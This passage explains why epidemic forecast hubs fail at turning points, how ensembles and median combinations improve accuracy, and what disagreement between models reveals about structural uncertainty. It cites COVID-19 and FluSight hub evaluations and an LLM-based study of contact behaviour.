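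Hub forecasts are least reliable when the trend changes. In the US COVID-19 hub, models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes. In FluSight's 2023–24 season, the national ensemble's 50% intervals missed both the rise in November and the fall in January. Coverage across models was lowest on 30 December, when admissions peaked.

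The date of a peak is even harder to forecast far in advance. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* found that forecasts made eight weeks ahead missed the date of peak deaths by an average of 29 days.

These errors follow from the models' assumptions about the future. The US hub asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but only 7 of the 28 models explicitly assumed that behaviour would change. The others mostly assumed that current conditions would continue, which works well in most weeks but fails when the trend changes direction.

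Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, tried to forecast people's behaviour. They gave language models contact diaries from before the pandemic and asked which contacts people would keep under current rules and infection levels. They used the answers to set the contact rates in a stochastic epidemic model of France. In forecasts of hospital admissions for autumn 2020, the epidemic model had an average WIS of 1,298, compared with 2,443 when its contact rates stayed at the latest values from mobility data.

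The two versions used the same stochastic transmission model, so the improvement came from a better estimate of how contacts would change. The largest errors still came in forecasts made just before the second lockdown, because the model assumed the rules would stay the same. The test was easier than real forecasting because the language models were trained on text written after 2020, which probably included accounts of the French lockdowns.

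A fair test of forecasting models has to include ordinary weeks as well as those in which the trend turned. Cramer and colleagues warn that judging models only by the turning points would reward one that predicts a dramatic change every week, because the test would ignore its false alarms.

### Machine learning with epidemic equations

Some recent models put epidemic equations inside a neural network. One of these, *EPI-SST* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), builds its forecast one step at a time with a renewal equation. At each step, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, adjusts a multiplier that acts as Rt. Limits on each adjustment keep the forecast from drifting too far, and a separate part of the network sets the width of the intervals. On data for COVID-19 admissions and deaths, measles and mumps, EPI-SST had smaller typical errors than nine other neural networks,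 with errors up to 14% smaller than those of the best of them. Four to six steps ahead, its probability forecasts scored 8 to 43% better than those of the strongest competitor. Chen and colleagues did not compare it with a hub ensemble, so these results do not show that it would have ranked first in a hub.

### Why ensembles do well

The European hub's first year gave the same result as the US hub's. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues found that the ensemble scored better than 83% of the participating models' forecasts of cases and 91% of their forecasts of deaths. In the US hub, the ensemble was the best forecast for a given place and week less often than any other model, but it was the most consistent, ranking in the top half more than 75% of the time.

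Part of the explanation is that the error of an average forecast is never larger than the average error of the models in it, and is smaller when their errors fall on opposite sides of the outcome. Suppose two models forecast 80 and 140 deaths and 100 people die. Their errors are 20 and 40, or 30 on average, but the average forecast of 110 is wrong by only 10. If the models had forecast 120 and 140, their average error and the error of their average forecast would both be 30. Averaging also never gives a worse WIS than the models' average because, as Bracher and colleagues show, the WIS can be written as an average of penalties for the individual quantiles, each of which grows in proportion to the quantile's distance from the outcome.

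An ensemble is not guaranteed to do as well as its best member. In *Assessing the accuracy of California county level COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts*, two individual models consistently beat the ensemble.

An ensemble improves more on its members when their errors are less correlated. If n models have equally large errors and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) times that of one model. With 20 models and a correlation of 0.5, the ensemble's typical error is 28% smaller than a single model's. With a correlation of 0.9, it is only 5% smaller. Near a turning point, most models wrongly continue the trend, so combining them helps least when hospitals most need a good forecast.

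A single absurd forecast can also distort a plain average. If five models predict 90, 100, 105, 110 and 1,000 deaths, their mean is 281 but their median is 105. Both COVID-19 hubs began with means and later switched to medians. The European hub switched after extreme forecasts made its ensemble's intervals very wide. When the European researchers compared several ways of building an ensemble, using the median mattered more than how they weighted the models.

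Béchade and colleagues tested six ensembles on their simulated epidemics. Three of them, including the simple median, had a better WIS than every individual model. The best ensemble's membership depended on the current Rt, but it scored only slightly better than the median, and in a real outbreak forecasters would have to estimate Rt first. On central forecasts alone, no ensemble beat the best individual models overall, so much of the benefit came from better prediction intervals.

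### Spread between models and noise within one

Random variation between runs of a single model can't show whether the model's structure is wrong, because every run uses the same equations. Another team may have made a different assumption about immunity, the generation time, testing or behaviour, and the difference between the two teams' forecasts then shows structural uncertainty that neither model's intervals include.

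Disagreement among models can also be a sign of a larger forecast error. In the simulated epidemics, Béchade and colleagues compared the error of the median ensemble with the spread of its members' forecasts, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. The error was small when the models agreed closely, but could be small or large when they disagreed.

The usual hub ensemble makes poor use of this information because it combines forecasts one quantile at a time. Suppose one model's 95% interval is 80 to 120 and another's is 180 to 220. Averaging their endpoints gives 130 to 170, which is no wider than either original interval and overlaps neither. Drawing half of the simulated outcomes from each model would preserve the disagreement. If both forecasts are normal with a standard deviation of 10, the combined distribution has a standard deviation of 51, compared with 10 for the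 averaged quantiles. The wider distribution is better when the disagreement comes from uncertainty about which assumption is right, but too wide when the models differ mostly because of errors that averaging would cancel.

Agreement between models is reassuring only if the models could have differed on the assumptions that affect the outcome. If 20 models all assume that current rules will continue, their forecasts on the day before an unexpected lockdown will all be wrong, even though they may be nearly identical.
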